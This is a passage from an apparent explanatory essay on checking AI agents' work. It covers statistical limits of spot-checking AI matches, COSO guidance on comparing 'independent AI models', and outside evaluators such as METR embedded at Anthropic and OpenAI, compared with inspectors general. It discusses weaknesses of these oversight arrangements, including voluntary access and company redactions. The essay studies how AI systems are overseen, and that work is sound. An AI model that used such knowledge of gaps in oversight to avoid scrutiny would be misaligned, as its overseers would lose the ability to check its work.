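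That distinction overstates what a small sample shows. If Omar repeats 25 of 1,000 matches, the other 975 still depend on the AI. Even if he finds no errors in the 25, the 90% upper bound on the error rate is about 8.8%, or 88 wrong matches in 1,000. A company that checks a small sample should therefore keep the same records as one that relies on the AI completely.

COSO also lists comparing the outputs of "independent AI models" as one way to validate results. It does not define independence, but two copies of the same model would be hard to describe as independent. The guidance is not legally binding, so its influence will depend largely on whether companies and their auditors adopt it.

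### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The people who approve and check an agent's work usually depend on the company that wants the work done. Since October 2026, two leading AI companies have let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators examine the companies' models and safeguards rather than individual actions, so their role is closer to an inspector general's than to Daniel's.

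In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Inspector general | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
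|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Statute, including subpoena power | The company's permission | Agreements with the company |
| Extent of access | Generally whatever an audit needs, though some agency heads can block sensitive audits | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope |
| Publication | Must send recommendations to Congress and post them online within three days | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

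Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's access at Anthropic may be as useful in daily work as an inspector general's, but it is less secure. An agency cannot lawfully end its inspector general's access because it dislikes a report, whereas a company could decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. Evaluators who expect to lose access over a critical report may soften their criticism. METR has not obviously done so, since in November it published a finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

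Redactions are a more immediate problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public cannot check it. When the Treasury Secretary blocks a sensitive audit, Congress receives the written reasons. AI companies could similarly give a government body the unredacted report and the reason for each redaction.
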